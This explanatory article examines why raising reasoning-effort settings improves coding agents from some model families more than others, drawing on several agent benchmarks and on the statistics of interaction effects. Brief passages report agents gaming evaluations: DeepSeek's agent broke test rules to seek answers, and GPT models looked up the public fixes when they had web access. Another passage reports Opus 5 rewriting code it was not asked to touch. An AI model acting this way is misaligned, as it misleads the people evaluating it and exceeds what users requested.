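# Why inference-time reasoning helps some AI model families more than others

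## Reasoning settings, agents and model families

Inference-time reasoning is text that an AI language model generates to work through a problem before it answers or acts. "Inference" means running a model after training. Most large AI companies now let users choose how much a model reasons, usually from a short menu that runs from low to max. More reasoning takes more time and money, but users hope it will bring better results. In tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, a higher setting raises the success rate a lot for some companies' models and a little for others, and it lowers the rate for a few.

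### Reasoning tokens

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Reasoning tokens are those it generates while working through a problem, before the reply or action the user sees. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, hides this text, bills it as output, and says it runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Anthropic, which makes Claude, shows a summary or nothing, and charges for the full text either way. A sample bill in *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. Both companies report the count, so outside testers can measure how much a model reasoned even though they can't read the reasoning.

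"Reasoning" is a technical term here. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka calls any model that outputs intermediate steps as it works through a task a "reasoning model", and warns against taking the word to mean that the model reasons as people do.

### One bug, turn by turn

An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model sends it a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

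*SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early coding agent of the same name, includes logs of several attempts to fix bugs. One bug was in pylint, a program that checks Python code for faults. Pylint can flag comments that start with a tag such as TODO, and users can add their own tags. A user had complained that the tag "???" did nothing.

The agent first reproduced the fault by creating a small file with two tagged comments, one marked YES and one marked ???, and running pylint on it. Pylint warned only about YES, which confirmed the complaint. The agent then searched the code for the option's name, "--notes", but the search tool treated the leading dashes as one of its own options and returned an error. The agent concluded that the term needed quotation marks, which it already had, and repeated the same search with the same result. On the third try it dropped the dashes and found 24 matches,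 nine of them in one file.

The agent opened that file and scrolled to the lines that build the pattern for recognising tags. To make the repair, it had to work out that the pattern required a word boundary (a place where a letter or digit meets some other character) after every tag, and that there is none between a question mark and a colon. It rewrote the pattern, ran pylint again, saw both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the change. The run took about a dozen actions.

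Every turn had the same three parts, which *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) labels thought, action and result. It defines an agent's trajectory as the full sequence of them. Thoughts and actions contributed different things to the pylint repair. The agent had to search for the file that held the option, because it could not have worked out which one it was by reflection. The diagnosis needed no new information, only a correct reading of lines already in the prompt. In *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, the blogger mesuvash argues more generally that a model reasoning alone has only what it learned in training, while each tool call brings in something from outside, so acting may keep helping after longer thought has stopped helping. The post has no measurements to support this, but the argument is still a good reason to be cautious about applying results from mathematics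 problems, where there is nothing to look up or run, to agents.

In another logged run, the agent was working on SymPy, a mathematics library. It reproduced the bug, made several poor searches, and then used up its budget scrolling through a very long file without submitting anything. Better planning might have saved the run, but longer reasoning at every step might equally have used up the budget sooner.

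The 2024 agent wrote its thoughts as visible text. Current models can generate hidden reasoning tokens at the same points, before the first action and between later ones. According to Anthropic, the first request after a new user message typically contains most of the reasoning. Later requests that only process a tool's output may contain none, even at the two highest reasoning settings.

### Harnesses, benchmarks and success rates

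A model's harness is the software around it that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits. It can be elaborate or very plain. SWE-agent's harness showed files about a hundred lines at a time, capped search results at 50 and rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. mesuvash describes a Claude agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. In a separate post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects how well they work.

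A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The best known for coding agents is SWE-bench, which draws on 2,294 real code changes from 12 Python projects (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Most testers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and it must make the tests that exposed the fault pass without breaking any that passed before. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the fraction of tasks solved the resolve rate; the more general name is "success rate". A repair can pass the tests without fixing the bug well. The pylint repair passed, but its pattern was looser than the one the project's maintainers wrote, and according to the SWE-agent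 analysis, it may have side effects that the tests do not catch.

Success also varies from run to run. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent might solve one task 90% of the time and another only 50% of the time, so it may fail a task today that it solved yesterday, even if nothing has changed. Testers therefore run each task several times and average the results. The gain from reasoning is the change in success rate on the same tasks when only the effort setting goes up.

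### Other ways to spend computing power

When a model reasons longer, it writes more within a single attempt. A user can also run several attempts. In a method called self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. Coding agents can work similarly, by doing several separate runs and then using some method to pick the best patch.

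Repeated attempts can change a score substantially even if the model reasons for the same length of time. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time, and all three will succeed about 42% of the time. Comparing the best of three attempts at high effort with a single attempt at low effort therefore mostly measures the effect of the extra attempts. Similarly, OpenAI's "pro" mode does more model work on each answer, and users set it separately from effort, so moving from standard mode at medium effort to pro mode at high effort changes two settings at once.

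Users can also pick a bigger model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, named Luna, Terra and Sol, each with its own range of effort settings. Raschka points out that their curves of score against cost overlap, so a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort. Effort is thus one of several ways to get better results, along with model size, tools and the number of attempts.

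### From a prompt to a menu

The first way to control a model's reasoning was to add a sentence to the prompt. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that putting "Let's think step by step" before the answer greatly improved results on tests of arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic. The technique required no worked examples and no changes to the model.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to produce such working without being prompted. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, highlighted that customers now had to pay for tokens they could not see. At launch the o1 API did not support tools, so the model could not be used in the kind of loop described above. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1 and its training recipe, which rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a computer can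 check. R1's reasoning could not be turned off, and the model wrote at length even in response to simple questions.

Labs then introduced several kinds of control over reasoning. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a switch that turned reasoning on or off. Older Claude models took a budget in tokens, according to Docker's developer guide *Thinking / Reasoning*, and so did Google's Gemini 2.5, according to *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026). OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini accepted the labels low, medium and high, and labels like these have since become the usual design. By late 2026 OpenAI's labels were none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, with each model supporting only some of them. Claude has five levels, from low to max, which ordinary users of the Claude app can pick from a menu. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has three. Inkling, from the American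 company Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1. These settings work because the labs trained the models to respond to them; putting the same words in another model's prompt would not have the same effect.

Current reasoning settings complicate any test. A tester who leaves every model at its default runs GPT-6.1 Sol at medium, Claude Fable 5.2 at high and Kimi K3 at max. Several leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, no longer let users switch reasoning off, so tests of them can compare different amounts of reasoning but have no baseline without it. Anthropic's guide to its setting, *Effort*, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and explains that it affects everything Claude writes, with fewer and terser tool calls at lower levels. Raising effort on a Claude agent may therefore change how much it does as well as how long it thinks.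 The same label can also correspond to different numbers of tokens, even among one company's models.

### What a model family is

A model family is a set of models from one lab that share much of their training, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI's documentation uses "family" more narrowly, for a single generation. The GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna can use one another's stored reasoning mid-conversation, but they can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5.

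Models in the same family resemble one another because labs build new models from old ones. DeepSeek trained R1 starting from its earlier model V3. Moonshot used two earlier models, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length, to generate training examples for Kimi K2.5. A lab is also likely to keep the data, methods and engineers behind its earlier successes. Similar responses to extra reasoning from ten Claude models are therefore much weaker evidence of a general pattern than similar responses from ten models made by different labs.

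However, a model can learn reasoning behavior from another family. NVIDIA taught its Nemotron 3 Ultra a medium-effort mode using examples written by one of OpenAI's openly available models. Models within a family can also differ. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produce different amounts of thinking at the same effort level, and that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check when given a long agent prompt at low effort.

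### The question, by way of two hospitals

Medical researchers have terms for problems like this one. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, test a drug, and each randomly assigns patients to a low or a high dose. At North, 50 in 100 patients recover on the low dose and 70 in 100 on the high dose. At South, the figures are 80 and 84.

The treatment is what the researchers change on purpose, here the step from low to high. The effect is how much that change alters the outcome, which is 20 patients in 100 at North and 4 in 100 at South. An effect that differs between the units treated is called a heterogeneous treatment effect.

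The gap could have many causes. North's patients may have been sicker, and the drug may help the very sick most. Severity would then be a moderator, which is a feature that the size of an effect varies with. Or "high" may mean six pills at North and two at South. In either case, the hospital's name predicts how much patients gain, so it is also a moderator, but it doesn't explain why the gains differ. A South patient who moved to North and took the same two pills might do no better.

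A confounder is a difference between the compared groups that could itself produce the result. Someone who compared South's high-dose patients (84 recoveries) with North's low-dose patients (50) would credit the drug with 34 extra recoveries, but most of these reflect differences in who was ill and how badly. Concluding that North's doctors are especially skilled with the drug would be a subtler version of the same mistake, since sicker patients or extra pills could explain all of North's advantage.

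Testers can measure how much extra reasoning helps an agent by running the same model on the same task at a lower and a higher effort setting, starting afresh each time. With enough runs, the gain within one model is fairly easy to establish. The gap between families is much harder to interpret, because models from different labs differ in how often they succeed without extra reasoning, how many reasoning tokens a higher setting adds, how they were trained, how they use the extra reasoning, and often which harness testers run them in. If extra reasoning helps one lab's agents and not another's, it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible, or how much the result shows about reasoning in general.

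## What happens when only the effort setting changes

The clearest evidence comes from tests that raise only the effort setting and keep the model, tasks and harness the same. One such test, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026), appeared in September 2026 on the website of Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building web applications. It gave coding agents 20 tickets, each for a new feature in an existing application named Fizzy. Each model attempted every ticket three times at its default setting, for a total of 60 runs, and then made another 60 runs at its highest setting.

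| Model | Settings compared | Runs solved, of 60 | Total cost | Reasoning tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 21 → 32 | $150 → $398 | 3 to 8 times as many* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 11 → 17 | $45 → $221 | 3 to 8 times as many* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0 → 16 | $1.69 → $29 | 3 to 8 times as many* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 19 → 19 | $548 → $1,146 | not reported |
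| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 15 → 19 | $591 → $902 | about 60% more |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 17 → 14 | $175 → $191 | 3% more |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 6 → 12 | $158 → $782 | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | high → xhigh | 9 → 10 | $254 → $395 | 25% more |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high → max | 7 → 10 | $23 → $33 | not reported |

*One range for all of OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's figures come from a repeat test, because in the first one its agent broke the rules to look for the answers. The testers also regraded every run after noticing that the harness restored the application's old tests before grading. An agent could finish a feature and still score zero because an outdated test failed.

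Luna changed the most. At medium effort it took 19 steps and three minutes per run, and it solved nothing. At max effort it took 90 steps and 19 minutes, ran the application's tests five times as often, and solved the task in only three fewer runs than either of the two Claude models. Its 60 runs cost $29 in total, about a fortieth of what Fable's cost.

Raising the effort setting from high to max did not visibly improve Fable's results. Its median run time rose from 23 minutes to 45 and its cost doubled, but it failed the same tickets on the same checks. The other models solved more runs with the extra effort. The added cost divided by the number of added successes was about $1.70 for Luna, $23 for Astra, $78 for Opus 5 and $104 for Muse.

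Raising the effort setting from medium did little for Gemini. It generated only 3% more reasoning tokens per step, and on 16 of the 20 tickets it kept failing at exactly the same points. It also solved three fewer runs, but the lost runs came from tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium, so chance could explain them. Because the amount of reasoning barely changed, the test doesn't show whether a large increase would help or hurt Gemini.

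Kryukov and his co-authors also started each model at its default effort setting, which was medium for the GPT models and high for the Claude models. Effort can be raised further from medium than from high, so part of the GPT models' advantage could come from the choice of starting point.

### Five models at the same five settings

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) avoided that difficulty by running two Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models at low, medium, high, xhigh and max effort. Its 53 tasks come from real changes to SGLang, an open-source program that companies use to run language models for their customers. The tasks are fairly large, with a median reference solution that changes 553 lines in seven files. All the models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a plain harness whose only tool is a command line, and an attempt ended after 350 steps or three and a half hours. Hidden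 tests checked the code. With three attempts per task, each figure below is a share of 159 attempts.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max | Change, low to max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 75.5% | +15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 57.9% | 64.2% | 61.0% | +12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | +35 points |
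| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.0% | 44.7% | 49.1% | 52.8% | 64.2% | +20 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.8% | 37.7% | 45.3% | 55.3% | 64.2% | +43 points |

All three GPT models improved with each increase in effort, and each gained around 10 points from xhigh to max. Opus 5 made nearly all of its gain by high. Raising the effort from high to max added three successes in 159 attempts and increased the average cost of a task from $9.89 to $17.40. Sonnet 5 had five fewer successes at max than at xhigh, a difference small enough to be noise.

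The Rails test measured Opus 5 from high to max, which covers only the flat end of its curve, but measured Sol and Luna from medium to max, where their curves climb a long way. A fairer comparison takes every model from medium to max. On SWE-Serve, that change raised scores by 7 points for Opus 5 and 6 for Sonnet 5, compared with 21 for Sol, 19 for Terra and 26 for Luna. The unequal starting points in the Rails test therefore probably exaggerated the gap between the two families, but they are unlikely to have created it.

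Another possible explanation is that Claude had less room to improve. Opus 5 at low effort already beat Sol at high, and Sol's larger gain only brought it level with Opus 5 at max. Five of the 53 tasks were never solved by any model, which set a practical ceiling on scores. But this explanation doesn't fit Sonnet 5 well. It started only 8 points above Sol, with plenty of room to improve, and finished 14 points below. Sol also caught up with Opus 5 while writing less, averaging 52,000 output tokens per task at max, compared with 122,000 for Opus 5.

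Extra effort can raise an agent's success rate by making it more consistent on tasks it already solves sometimes, or by letting it solve new ones. Luna improved in both ways. At low effort, it solved 15 of the 53 tasks at least once in three attempts and 6 all three times. At max effort, it solved 39 at least once and 27 all three times. Opus 5 went from 36 to 43 tasks solved at least once, and from 29 to 37 solved all three times.

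For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests included starting the whole system and sending it real requests. Across the 11 models that Williams and colleagues tested, about a third of the patches that passed every other test failed these. Higher effort raised the GPT-5.6 models' overall pass rates, but even at max effort, a substantial gap remained between passing the other tests and passing these.

Williams and colleagues also ran a pilot in which the agents had access to the internet, where the real SGLang fixes are public. The GPT-5.6 models looked up the fixes more often when they reasoned more. At medium effort, at least one of the three models retrieved material from the actual fix on 4% of tasks, compared with 32% at xhigh. If the main test had allowed this, some of the gain from reasoning would have come from copying, so Williams and colleagues cut off the agents' access to the public web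 and to the project's code online.

### One model, two tasks, opposite results

Claude Opus 4.7 has been through two tests that both moved it from high to xhigh, and the results point in opposite directions.

In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where teams post and sort notes about a finished project. The main comparison of effort settings uses 36 of the runs, 18 at each setting. At each setting, six agents worked normally, six also had a tool for testing the application in a browser, and six also had a long prompt asking for polished visual design. A human evaluator then checked 14 features. A feature earned three points if it worked the first time, two if the agent fixed it after a single message describing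 the fault, and one if it never worked.

At high effort, 5 of the 18 applications worked perfectly on the first try, compared with 16 of 18 at xhigh. The total number of corrective messages fell from 16 to 3. The average score understates this difference. It rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42, because a feature still earned two of its three points if the agent had to repair it.

The improvement also added only 9% to 29% to the median cost, depending on the condition. The browser-testing tool added 42% to 68% and improved neither the score nor reliability. Most of the high-effort failures were faults in installing the application or packaging it to run elsewhere, which a tool for looking at web pages could not catch.

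In the ordinary runs, without the tool or the design prompt, the median output was 46,000 tokens at high effort and 45,000 at xhigh, and the median time was about nine minutes at both. First-try successes still rose from two in six to six in six. Mehta infers that the extra deliberation is more than additional text. That may be right, but there were only six runs at each setting and they were not randomly assigned, so chance or some unrecorded difference could also have contributed.

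A further set of runs, made several weeks later, used a one-paragraph version of the design prompt. At both high and xhigh, only one run in six was perfect on the first try. Mehta leaves these runs out of the main comparison. Including them changes the totals to 6 of 24 at high and 17 of 24 at xhigh. The difference is still large, but the later runs suggest that a single paragraph of instructions can eliminate the benefit.

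The other test of Opus 4.7 involved reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles from security competitions, in which the agent must recover a secret string hidden in a compiled program. With the harness and tools held fixed, Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% of a matched subset of the puzzles at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at xhigh.

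The decline is small. These figures come from the harder of the two puzzle collections, which has 61 puzzles, so each step down is about two puzzles at most. That is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, but it makes it unlikely that reasoning produces a gain anywhere near as large as Mehta's.

Two GPT models behaved differently on the same kind of puzzle, improving only at the highest effort setting. GPT-5 rose from 36.4% at baseline to 43.6% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialized for code, rose from 24.1% to 34.5%. Both did worse at medium than at baseline, so testing only up to medium would have suggested that extra reasoning hurts GPT models.

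Opus 4.7 may have gained in one test and not the other because the two tests involve different kinds of failure. An agent can catch a packaging mistake by checking its work more carefully. Benkraouda and colleagues found that on the difficult puzzles, agents typically mapped out a program's structure but then failed to understand the program well enough to write a solution. They conclude that the models lack the necessary competence and that more resources would not supply it. Their data allow another explanation, because 85% of Opus 4.7's failures ended with the agent running out of budget. If each step uses more of the budget at a higher setting, the agent gets fewer steps.

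### When the best setting is not the highest

FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by people who maintain open-source projects. The grading reflects what those maintainers would accept. Code must work, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated parts alone. Automatic checks can limit which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A solution that fails any mandatory check scores zero. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting and publishes the average for the best setting.

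The published results therefore show where each model peaked. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists these results for the 100 hardest tasks, mostly as they stood in October 2026.

| Setting with the best score | Models and scores |
|---|---|
| Medium | Claude Opus 5.5 (54.6), Claude Opus 5 (53.4), Claude Fable 5.1 (50.9), GPT-6.1 Sol (50.2), Gemini 3.8 Flash (41.2), Gemini 3.6 Flash (34.4) |
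| High | Grok 4.6 (48.0), Grok 4.7 (47.6) |
| Xhigh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (52.1) |
| Max | GPT-6 Astra (53.3), GPT-6 Sol (49.3), GPT-6 Luna (42.4) |

Knowing which setting scored highest does not show how much worse the others were. If a model scores about the same at all five settings, which one scores highest is a matter of chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the models ran in different harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, which complicates comparing scores between models. This matters much less for finding a single model's best setting.

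Opus 5 may peak early because it makes unnecessary changes at higher effort. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* quotes Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers, who says that at higher effort the model tends to rewrite surrounding code even when the task needs only a small fix. In Lee's example, Opus 5 changed one character at low effort, while at xhigh it made the same repair and also reworked 34 nearby lines. FrontierCode treats unrequested changes as errors. A benchmark that ran only functional tests would have scored the two solutions equally, and a programmer who wanted the old code tidied might have preferred the longer one. Whether extra reasoning helps Opus 5 on such a task therefore depends partly on the grading criteria.

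Lee's explanation may not explain every such drop. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's own charts for Opus 5 show slightly lower scores at max than at xhigh on two other benchmarks, Frontier-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed max as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated business, but Anthropic corrected this to high two days later.

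Labs' effort charts need careful reading even when they slope upward, because labs choose which benchmarks to show and often run the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that its Frontier-Bench chart comes from an internal run in the mini-SWE-agent harness, with five attempts per task. When safety filters blocked a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, so the curve includes some of Opus 4.8's results. The same post reports that Opus 5 at its lowest setting passed more tasks than any other model on AutomationBench, a test of business processes, so the choice of model mattered more on those tasks than the effort setting.

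More effort has also brought little improvement in web research. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, describes a test in which FutureSearch gave four leading models more than 150 real research tasks. For three of them, higher effort produced "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more". FutureSearch's explanation is that the difficulty lay in finding information, and thinking longer does not find any. This fits mesuvash's argument that a model reasoning alone can draw only on what it learned in training. However, FutureSearch ran the test in early 2026, and labs have since replaced the models it used.

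Tasks can also be too easy to show a gain from higher effort. Saxton ran one mid-sized model on a piece of faulty code and on a set of ten mathematics problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks. Raising effort from low to high only made the runs slower, by roughly 50% on the code and a third on the mathematics. These results don't show whether more effort would help on harder tasks, and Saxton does not claim they do.

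### Which family gains more

GPT models gained more from their top effort settings than Claude models did on the Rails tickets, SWE-Serve and the reverse-engineering puzzles. Those tests alone could suggest that OpenAI's models make better use of extra reasoning, or at least that raising their effort setting improves their results more.

Results on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks suggest the reverse. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that this Claude model's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. This comparison calls for caution because GPT-5.5 is older than any of the GPT models in the Rails test, and tasks that a model almost never solves may be too hard for it however long it reasons. The flat Claude results elsewhere call for the same caution, because Fable 5.1 gained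 nothing between high and max effort on the Rails tickets even though its predecessor, Fable 5, improved sharply on FrontierCode.

Individual models are somewhat more consistent than families. Three models took both the Rails test and SWE-Serve with the same change in effort setting, and their gains ranked in the same order on both. Luna gained 27 points on the Rails test and 26 on SWE-Serve, Sol gained 10 and 21, and Opus 5 gained 7 and 2. But both tests involve adding to or changing existing software, so this agreement covers a narrow range of work. On FrontierCode, Opus 5 did best at medium effort, which is below the range the Rails test examined.

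Models from the same lab also respond differently to effort, sometimes by more than the two families do. On SWE-Serve, raising effort from low to medium gave Terra one more success in 159 attempts and gave Luna 27 more, although OpenAI released them as two sizes of the same generation. On FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 did best at medium and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at xhigh. GPT-6 Sol did best at max, and its direct successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, at medium.

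## Measuring whether one family gains more than another

On the Rails tickets, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose by 18 percentage points at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved the same number of runs as before. With 60 runs per setting, both changes are uncertain by many points, and the difference between them is more uncertain than either. These results therefore don't establish that extra reasoning helps Astra and does nothing for Fable.

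### Gains and contrasts

A model's gain from reasoning is the difference between two probabilities, for the same tasks and harness:

gain = P(success at high effort) − P(success at low effort)

Each probability is the success rate that the model would average over a very large number of runs, and a test with 60 runs only estimates it. The family contrast is the difference between two gains:

contrast = gain of family A − gain of family B

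The contrast does not depend on which family scores higher overall. On SWE-Serve, Claude Opus 5 scored at least as high as GPT-5.6 Sol at every setting, but it gained less than half as much from low to max.

Statisticians usually estimate the contrast with a regression, which fits all the runs at once:

success = a + b × High + c × GPT + d × (High × GPT) + error

Here success is 1 for a solved run and 0 for a failed one. High is 1 for runs at the higher setting and GPT is 1 for runs by a GPT model; otherwise each is 0. For Fable and Astra, a is Fable's success rate at its default setting (31.7%), b is Fable's gain (zero), and c is Astra's lead over Fable at their defaults (3.3 points). The product High × GPT equals 1 only for Astra's runs at max, so d is how much more Astra gained than Fable (18.3 points). This product is the effort-by-family interaction, and an interaction test checks whether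 d differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

A regression with no product term estimates a single gain for both models. In this example the estimate would be 9.2 points, which matches neither model's actual gain. This would happen even with the GPT term included, because that term only allows for different starting levels.

### Working through the Rails counts

The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if the test were repeated. For a success rate p measured over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Astra's rate was 35% at medium, with a standard error of 6.2 points, and 53% at max, with a standard error of 6.4. The squares of the standard errors add when estimates are independent, so the gain has a standard error of √(6.2² + 6.4²), or 8.9 points. The same calculation on Kryukov and colleagues' published counts gives the following results.

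| Model | Gain, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.7 | 5.7 | 15 to 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.3 | 8.9 | 1 to 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0 | 7.7 | −5 to 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10.0 | 6.5 | −3 to 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.7 | 8.2 | −9 to 23 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.0 | 6.4 | −7 to 17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11 to 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 | −17 to 17 |
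| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5.0 | 8.0 | −21 to 11 |

Researchers conventionally call an estimate statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Astra's gain is just above that threshold, at 2.06 standard errors. Fable's gain is not significant, but its confidence interval extends to 17 points, so Fable's true gain could be nearly as large as the one measured for Astra.

The two gains differ by 18.3 points, with a standard error of √(8.9² + 8.5²), or 12.3. That difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and its interval runs from −6 to 42. One gain is significant and the other is not, but the difference between them is not significant. Gelman and Stern described the mistake of assuming otherwise in a 2006 paper. It is easy to make when reading a table of effort results, because readers naturally sort the models into those that gained and those that didn't.

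Averaging over several models reduces the standard error. The three GPT models gained 18.3 points on average and the two Claude models 3.3, a contrast of 15 points with a standard error of 7.3, which just passes the threshold. That standard error is correct only if these five models are the whole of both families. If they are a sample of what the two labs produce, the standard error should be calculated from how much models from the same lab differ. The contrast is then about 2.6 standard errors from zero, short of the roughly 3.2 needed with only five models.

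SWE-Serve provides stronger evidence, with 159 attempts per model at each setting. From medium to max, the GPT models gained 22.4 points on average and the Claude models 6.3. The 16.1-point difference is close to the one on the Rails tickets, but its standard error is only 4.9, so the difference is more than three standard errors from zero. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between these five models on those tasks, though a significance test cannot show what caused it.

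### Could all nine gains be the same?

Picking out Astra and Fable for comparison after seeing their scores is a little unfair, since they were chosen for being different. Cochran's Q avoids this by testing all the gains together. It takes the distance of each gain from their weighted average, divides by that gain's standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares:

Q = sum of ((gain − average gain) / standard error)²

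Gains measured more precisely get more weight in the average. If all nine models had the same true gain, Q would average 8, the number of models minus one (its "degrees of freedom"). On the Rails counts, Q is 16.6, and chance would produce a value at least that high about 3.5% of the time if the true gains were equal.

Without Luna, however, Q is 5.4 on 7 degrees of freedom, which is less than chance alone would produce on average. Almost all the evidence that the nine models respond differently therefore comes from Luna. The other eight may still differ from each other, because with standard errors of six to nine points, real differences of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

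Even the result with Luna is fragile. Luna failed all 60 of its runs at medium, so the formula gives its success rate a standard error of zero. That is too low, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 60 runs in a row about one time in twenty. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count, which lowers Q to 15.1, just under the threshold.

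### Repeated runs and shared tickets

All these errors assume 60 independent runs, but each model made three attempts at each of 20 tickets, so the data are clustered. Three attempts at one ticket provide less information than one attempt at each of three different tickets, because a ticket that is too hard on the first attempt will probably be too hard on the third.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard error formulas for clustered data, both for one model's score and for a comparison of two. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that standard errors that account for clustering can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to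 60% too small.

For a gain, the simplest remedy is to work ticket by ticket. A tester averages the three runs at each setting, subtracts the low average from the high one, and ends up with 20 differences. The standard error then comes from how much those 20 numbers vary. Its square has two parts:

squared error = (variance of the true gain across tickets) / (number of tickets) + (run-to-run noise) / (number of tickets × runs per ticket)

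More repeats shrink only the second part. A tester who ran each ticket a hundred times would know almost exactly how effort affects those 20 tickets, but would still be judging its effect on other tickets from only 20.

Working this way can make the standard error larger or smaller, and Luna's results show how far it can move in each direction. Luna's 16 successes at max could have come from 16 different tickets, each solved once in three attempts, which would make the standard error of its gain 3.1 points rather than 5.7. They could also have come from just six tickets, five of them solved every time, which would make it 9.9. Substituting 9.9 into the test of all nine gains lowers Q from 16.6 to under 10.

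The standard error of 8.5 points for Fable's gain is probably too large. Kryukov and colleagues found that Fable failed the same tickets at both settings. If a model always solves certain tickets and always fails the others, its gain on them will be zero every time, and a standard error of 8.5 points badly overstates the noise. The evidence that more effort did nothing for Fable on these 20 tickets is therefore stronger than the simple calculation suggests. A claim about other tickets would have to allow for some that are just beyond Fable's reach at high effort, which this set may not contain.

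Giving two models the same tickets also helps when comparing them. If effort helps both models on the same tickets and neither on the rest, subtracting one model's gain from the other's on each ticket cancels the gain they share and makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends such question-by-question differences whenever two models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, showed that this can make a comparison several times more powerful.

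Ruby on Rails has since changed its scoring. It now scores each run from 0 to 1, with extra credit for optional checks once the required ones pass, and averages the runs within each task first so that every task counts equally. The formula for success rates no longer applies to these scores, but the ticket-by-ticket method works unchanged.

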